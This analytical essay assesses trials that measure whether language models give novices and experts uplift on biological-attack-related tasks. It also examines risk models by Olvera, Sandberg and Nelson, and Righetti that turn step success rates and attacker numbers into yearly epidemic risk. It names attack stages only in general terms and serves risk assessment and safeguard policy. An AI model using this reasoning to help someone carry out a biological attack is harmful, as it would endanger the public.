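Suppose that P(t) is the share of the control group that has succeeded after t hours. If a model only makes everyone k times as fast, the model group's share after t hours should be P(kt). If k is 3, for example, the model group should have the same success rate after ten hours as the control group has after thirty. The table gives invented figures for this case and for one in which the control group gets stuck.

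| Hours worked | Model group | Control group, if the model only saves time | Control group, if search gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 90 | 50% | 45% | 15% |

After ten hours the two control groups look the same, so a trial that stopped then would not show whether the model added convenience or capability, however many people it recruited. The first control group takes 30 hours to do what the model group did in ten, and the second never manages it.

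The safe shows why "enough time" needs a limit. Maisy could open it without help by trying all ten billion combinations, but at ten seconds each this would take her more than 3,000 years. Strictly speaking, someone who tells her the number has only saved her time. With a three-digit padlock, trying every number would take less than three hours, and the same help would be a convenience. Good feedback can also save an enormous amount of time. If the safe clicked whenever she had one more digit right, she would need at most a hundred tries, or about 17 minutes. An adviser who can say which step of a failed attempt went wrong gives similar feedback, although real experiments give more clues on their own than a silent lock does.

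Likewise, a novice with five years could take a biology degree and learn much of what a model would have told them. Given enough time, almost any help counts as convenience. The sensible limit is the time the attacker would actually spend, which depends on money, patience, deadlines and fear of discovery. If a task takes 300 hours with search and 30 with a model, a person who would give up after 100 hours can finish it only with the model, even though the model adds nothing but speed.

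### The trials give a mixed answer

None of the main trials set out to run this test, but several recorded something that bears on it.

The clearest sign that a control group got stuck comes from the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, who collected people's best answers every half hour. The model group's scores rose over time on most sets of tasks, while the control group's remained "largely static". If the control group had only been slower, its scores should have kept rising.

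But most tasks had a limit of a few hours or less, which is not long to learn part of a new subject, and participants had little reason to persist. A flat line may mean that searching could not help them or that they had stopped trying hard. The trial doesn't show what a determined person would have managed in a month.

The long virology project, where the control group kept up, can't settle this question because every participant started with the key published paper. If having the paper closed the gap, a librarian or a well-informed friend could have closed it as well as a model. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that error correction mattered more than gathering information. The comparison was also flawed because the models did not receive the paper and had to find relevant work themselves, and because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the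 instructions to participants.

RAND's teams had seven weeks, and the plans from teams with a model did not differ significantly from those of teams with only internet search. This is what one would expect if the search teams had caught up, but nobody scored the plans halfway through, so there is no evidence that the model teams were ever ahead. OpenAI's participants spent too little time on each question to test whether search catches up.

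Two of Anthropic's trials with Claude, one lasting two days and the other four, allow a rough comparison of time limits. If the trials were comparable, the two extra days raised the control group's average score by only 0.07 out of 1. At that rate, the control group would have needed roughly nine more days to match the group with Claude. But each group had only about ten people, so a gain that small could easily be chance, and there is little reason to think people keep improving at a steady rate.

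The Active Site trial had the longest follow-up, eight weeks in a laboratory. On cell culture, the group using the model succeeded sooner on average, which suggests that the model saved time. That group was also still ahead at the end, which suggests that the model added ability, but the final gap was not quite statistically significant. It might or might not have closed with another month.

The other laboratory tasks give less evidence that the models added ability. In the DNA task, the models seem to have made people faster at requesting materials, but not more often correct. Hong and colleagues also set an intermediate goal for each task, and more people in the model group reached it on every task except producing the harmless virus. A lead at that stage that disappears by the end could mean that the models only saved people time, or that they helped with the easy steps and failed at the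 hard ones. Too few people finished the tasks to tell which explanation is right.

The trial also banned asking for help online. Posting a question on a forum is slow, but it is the closest thing on the ordinary internet to having a model diagnose a failure. If forums would have helped, the trial overstates how much of the model's advantage internet users couldn't match with more time.

### Convenience for one person, capability for another

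The catch-up test can give different results for different people doing the same task. An expert already knows what to ask and which sources to trust, and can spot most mistakes. Graders estimated that work biologists did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it. They were describing convenience, since they assumed the biologists could eventually have done the work anyway. A novice who has never heard of the relevant method might not manage it even in 150 days, so the same answer from the same model may let them do something they otherwise couldn't.

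Novices are also the most likely to follow a bad answer. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, OpenAI said in 2024 that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts, because models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. On this view, the help goes to experts, who need it least. It gives a novice a new capability only if the novice can act on it, either because the task is easy to perform and check or because the model is rarely wrong.

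Some people fall between these two. A trained biologist who moves into an unfamiliar field may not know where to look, but can use a good answer. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may lower the barrier of "absorptive capacity", roughly the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and use it, even if the risks are not transformative. People with some training already have part of that capacity, which a model can build on.

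In his interview, Moulange also criticises researchers for focusing too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He thinks the real danger lies with "mid-tier actors". The trials so far give this view only limited support, and Active Site's check for such an effect covered only cell culture. A better test would use a task that depends on specialist knowledge, recruit people who are competent in a neighbouring field, and let the control group keep working long after the model group had finished.

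## When does a gain in access change the risk of an attack?

A trial can show that people with a language model finish a task more often than people with a search engine, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they manage everything else it requires, and how much harm follows. Trial participants want only to finish the task, often use equipment that someone else bought, and don't have to avoid getting caught. To estimate risk from a trial result, a researcher has to estimate the other factors separately.

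### Seven steps in a row

An attack requires several steps to succeed one after another. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera lists typical steps for a biological attack, such as obtaining materials, growing an organism, keeping it stable, testing it and deploying it. Olvera's example has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. If success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

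| Change | Chance of completing all seven steps | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at 50% | 0.8% | – |
| One step raised to 75% | 1.2% | 1.5 times |
| One step raised to 100% | 1.6% | 2 times |
| All seven steps raised to 60% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |

A modest gain at every step of an attack can raise the chance of success more than perfect help with one step. A trial that tests a single task could therefore find a small gain and miss a larger overall effect, if the language model helps about as much with the other steps. It could also find a large gain on a task that is only one of many obstacles, and so overstate the overall effect.

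Olvera concludes that even if a language model helps with some steps, the overall odds of success will remain extremely low. That is true for any one person, who would still fail about 99 times in 100. But the risk to the public depends on how many attempts succeed. If 1,000 people tried, raising the chance of success at one step to 75% would increase the expected number of successful attacks from about eight to twelve.

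The steps of a real attack are not equally hard. Suppose six steps each have an 80% chance of working and the seventh has a 2% chance. The attack as a whole then has a 0.5% chance of success. Making one of the easy steps certain raises that to only 0.7%, while raising the hard step from 2% to 20% raises it to 5.2%. So it matters a good deal whether a trial tested the hard step or an easy one.

### Three ways the simple sum goes wrong

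Steps are rarely independent, because a careful and capable person tends to do well at all of them. Suppose that one person in five has a 90% chance of success at each step and the other four have a 40% chance. The average is still 50% per step, but about 9.7% of the group would complete all seven steps, about twelve times as many as multiplying the averages predicts. Nearly all of those successes come from the more capable fifth. Multiplying average success rates therefore understates the danger from a mixed group and doesn't show which people in it are dangerous.

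People can also try again. If everyone had three independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing a step would rise from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all seven from 0.8% to 39%. This gain is far larger than any in the table, but it assumes that people know when a step has failed and do something different next time. Olvera points out that checking each stage is slow and risky, and that anyone who skips the checks may discover a failure three steps later. A language model that correctly diagnosed failures would make repeated attempts more useful, and a trial that gives people only one attempt would not show this.

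Finally, information can't help with some steps. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially only with the early stage of finding and sourcing what is needed. Biological materials spoil, equipment breaks down, and a secret group can't simply call a repair service. If information could affect only three of the seven steps, even perfect help with all three would raise the overall chance only to 6.25%. That is still eight times the starting chance, so this limit isn't necessarily reassuring.

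### Many amateurs or a few experts?

The same arithmetic helps show who is most likely to carry out an attack. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model people as differing in "power", roughly their skill and resources. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Someone with a chance *s* of passing each of *N* independent steps completes them all with probability *sᴺ*. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

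When an attack requires many steps, powerful actors have such an advantage that one of them is the likely perpetrator, although weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly come to make up most of the successful attackers. For example, imagine a million amateurs who pass each step 20% of the time and 100 specialists who pass each step 90% of the time. If all of them tried a seven-step attack, about 13 amateurs and 48 specialists would succeed. If the attack had three steps, about 8,000 amateurs and 73 specialists would succeed.

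A language model or an automated laboratory service could therefore increase the share of the danger that comes from amateurs by removing steps, even if it didn't make anyone much better at the remaining ones. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what people can do. They recommended making sure that the steps are hard enough and that people can't easily bypass them.

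The paper's main finding is that amateurs, as a group, do not pose most of the danger, though its abstract says they can when an attack has few steps. Montague (2023) summarised the paper as arguing that they do. Montague recommended concentrating on intelligence work that can detect the large research programmes needed to develop the worst weapons. That advice fits attacks that require many steps, but fits less well if new tools reduce the number of steps.

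### From ten people in a hundred to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to estimate risk from a trial result. Righetti wrote it at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, and was also a senior author of the Active Site trial. His calculation covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

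He asked what would happen if a language model let 10 percentage points more science and engineering graduates make a known virus in a laboratory, and helped them write attack plans that a panel of judges considered satisfactory. For each of three groups, he estimated how many people have the money to try, what share could do the laboratory work, what share of those could also manage the practical side, and how many would want to try.

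| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could then manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The arrows show the change he assumed the language model would make. (His tables describe the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who succeed.) He then assumed a 20% chance that a released virus would start an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it did.

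Multiplying down the column for graduates without the language model gives the yearly risk of an epidemic from that group. Of the 20 million people in it, 1% could do the laboratory work and 26% of those could manage the rest, which leaves 52,000. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack from this group is about 0.16%. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the group adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic.

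Righetti estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic from all three groups together at 0.15% without the language model and 1.05% with it, or roughly one epidemic in 670 years compared with one in 95. His estimate of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000, a difference he valued at about $100 billion.

### How much of the increase comes from the ten points?

Righetti's sevenfold increase in risk combines several changes. Besides having ten more people in a hundred succeed in one group, he raised the success rates of the other two groups and doubled the share of non-specialists who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something that has become easier. Making his changes one at a time, with the rounded inputs in the table, separates their effects.

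| Inputs changed | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success in the other two groups as well | 0.69% |
| Non-specialists' willingness to try as well | 1.14% |

The ten-point gain alone roughly triples the risk and accounts for about a third of the total increase. Nearly half of the increase appears only when the number of people willing to attempt an attack doubles, and no uplift trial measures that change. These figures differ slightly from the published ones, which come from simulations over a range of values for each input.

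His sensitivity checks support this. Raising graduates' laboratory success alone to 10% kept the estimate below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their willingness to one in a million kept it below 33,000, but doing both took it above 100,000. So the effect of a more capable language model depends heavily on whether its capability attracts people who would not otherwise have tried.

His scenario includes better attack plans, but he assumed no change in the share of people who could manage the practical side. The extra people a language model brings in would probably be less able than those who could have succeeded alone, and he assumed that this cancels the benefit of better plans. He may be right, but the assumption means that better planning has almost no visible effect on his result.

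### Objections to the estimate

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. With the language model, his 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, so its lower end is the same as his central estimate without one. He describes his figures as expected deaths, but they are the medians of his simulations. The average, which is what "expected" normally means, is probably several times higher, because the range extends much further above the median than below it.

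Nobody can check the estimate against events in any reasonable time. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 98.5%. At 1.05% it would still be 90%, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence about which figure was correct.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, somewhat below his. But they had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, which may have pulled them towards his figures. Some reviewers' ranges also didn't overlap.

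A larger survey collected forecasts before participants could see his numbers, although he helped run it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median forecast among 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. This increase is also severalfold, but the outcome and conditions are different, so it is only a loose check on his numbers.

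*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking experts to estimate every input at each of several levels of AI capability, whereas Righetti asked about two scenarios. A developer could then test a new language model and read off the estimated risk. The method uses a Delphi study, in which experts see and discuss one another's reasoning, and adds a simulated version in which language models replace the experts. The method would make converting capability into risk faster and more consistent, but it wouldn't improve estimates of how many people want to start an epidemic.

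### Slight help for millions, or great help for a few?

If the share of the 20 million graduates who are capable rose by one percentage point, that would add 200,000 capable people, more than all 150,000 specialists in Righetti's table. This is a strong reason not to dismiss a small uplift among novices.

One objection to focusing on novices is that almost none of them want to hurt anyone. With Righetti's inputs, a one-point gain among graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk, while doubling the specialists' laboratory success adds 0.12. The specialists matter more because he assumed that they are ten times as likely to try an attack and more than twice as likely to manage the practical side. If both groups were equally willing, the graduates would matter more. Whether novices or experts are the greater concern therefore depends largely on their relative willingness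 to attack, which nobody has measured.

There is little evidence on intent. A database of attempts to acquire unconventional weapons records 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A review of cases for Righetti estimated that about two science graduates might have switched to an agent capable of causing an epidemic if they had been able to. He inferred from this a rate of about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates, then raised the estimate to 0.03 after comparing it with other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents.

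The figure could be too high, because most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and an epidemic would also kill people on their own side. It could also be too low, because public records miss plots that people abandoned or that police never publicised. For one poison, the public record suggests an attempt in the United States about every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was more than ten a year. Violence also comes in waves, so a widely publicised attack might inspire others.

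The number of attackers falls further because many give up. Righetti estimated from past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers quit each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would reach three months and 8% a year. A language model that lets novices succeed after a year of work would therefore help few real attackers, while one that lets them succeed in three months would help many more. An eight-week trial is closer than it may appear to the time most attackers would put in.

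### How large an effect should count?

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial used a threshold of 8 out of 10 for accuracy. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the quality of a written answer, which may concern an easy or a hard step of an attack. It also doesn't specify how many more people would have to reach it before anyone should act.

METR argues that because the Active Site trial has established how well novices do without AI, a later trial that found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points would be more informative to policymakers. METR does not propose 15 points as a threshold. Added to the control group's 6.6%, it would mean that about 22% of novices finished, 3.3 times the control group's rate.

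The trial's highest estimate comes closer to that size, but only by extrapolation. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis puts the upper limit of the likely gain on a typical single task at a ratio of 2.62. If the same ratio held for finishing all three core tasks, a base rate of 6.6% would rise to about 17%, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. That is slightly more than the gain in Righetti's scenario, so an effect at the top of the likely range could be serious by his calculation. However, the direct result for the three tasks was a small loss, and his scenario concerns a complete, harder task over three months.

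Neither the trial nor the calculation settles how a gain measured on one task carries over to a harder one. Suppose the true ratio were 2.62, and graduates' real success rate without AI were 1%, as Righetti assumes. Carrying over the ratio would raise their success rate to 2.6%, while carrying over the gain in percentage points would raise it to nearly 12%. With his other baseline inputs, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.21% in the first case and to 0.50% in the second. A language model that removes one common obstacle may multiply success by about the same factor on an easy task and a hard one, but if it removes the main obstacle, the gain in points could be just as large on the hard task. Finding out which is right would require trials at more than one level of difficulty.

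Forecasters expected risk to rise more slowly than uplift. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the control group finished. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if much of the danger comes from accidents, states or trained biologists, since a trial of novices provides little evidence about them. The figures are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the initial risk. In Righetti's baseline, the two non-specialist groups account for about a quarter.

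The forecasters changed their estimates only a little after seeing the actual results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

One way to decide how large an effect matters is to start from the harm it would cause. On Righetti's inputs, each extra percentage point in the share of graduates who are capable adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, this averages nearly 800 deaths a year, which many people would call meaningful. But a trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 6.6% to 7.6%. If these inputs are roughly right, the smallest effect worth worrying about is far too small for a trial to detect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" isn't enough to justify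 leaving a language model unprotected.

Still, a possible uplift doesn't justify every restriction. The calculation's inputs could be ten times too high, and it leaves out the harm to medicine from blocking biology questions. Righetti himself argued for targeted safeguards and against overreaction, comparing such safeguards to seatbelts, which made cars safer without a ban on driving.

### What specialists disagreed about in 2026

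Specialists who seem to disagree about "the risk" are often discussing different parts of the chain. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes several of them. Joe Torres, a researcher on the Active Site trial, thinks its findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Cassidy Nelson, who developed the risk-chain model with Sandberg and is now at the Centre for Long-term Resilience, suggests that people with advanced biology degrees may have a better chance of gaining from AI. Both can be right, since they are discussing different columns of Righetti's table.

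Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, stresses that having the right components is a long way from releasing a working agent. Olvera makes a similar point about the later steps. These are reasons to think the overall chance of an attack is low, but they don't show that a language model leaves that chance unchanged. No public trial has tested whether a language model helps people make a dangerous organism or produce it at scale.

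Torres also says the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps laboratory experts or people who are unusually skilled at using AI. If skill with AI matters most, sorting people by their degrees, as Righetti does, could lead to the wrong conclusion about which group is most dangerous.

Righetti told the newspaper that the fact that any novices succeeded in the trial should not be dismissed. That is a fair warning about how hard the laboratory work is. But five of the nine people who finished had only the internet, so their success is better evidence of what novices could already do than of what language models add.
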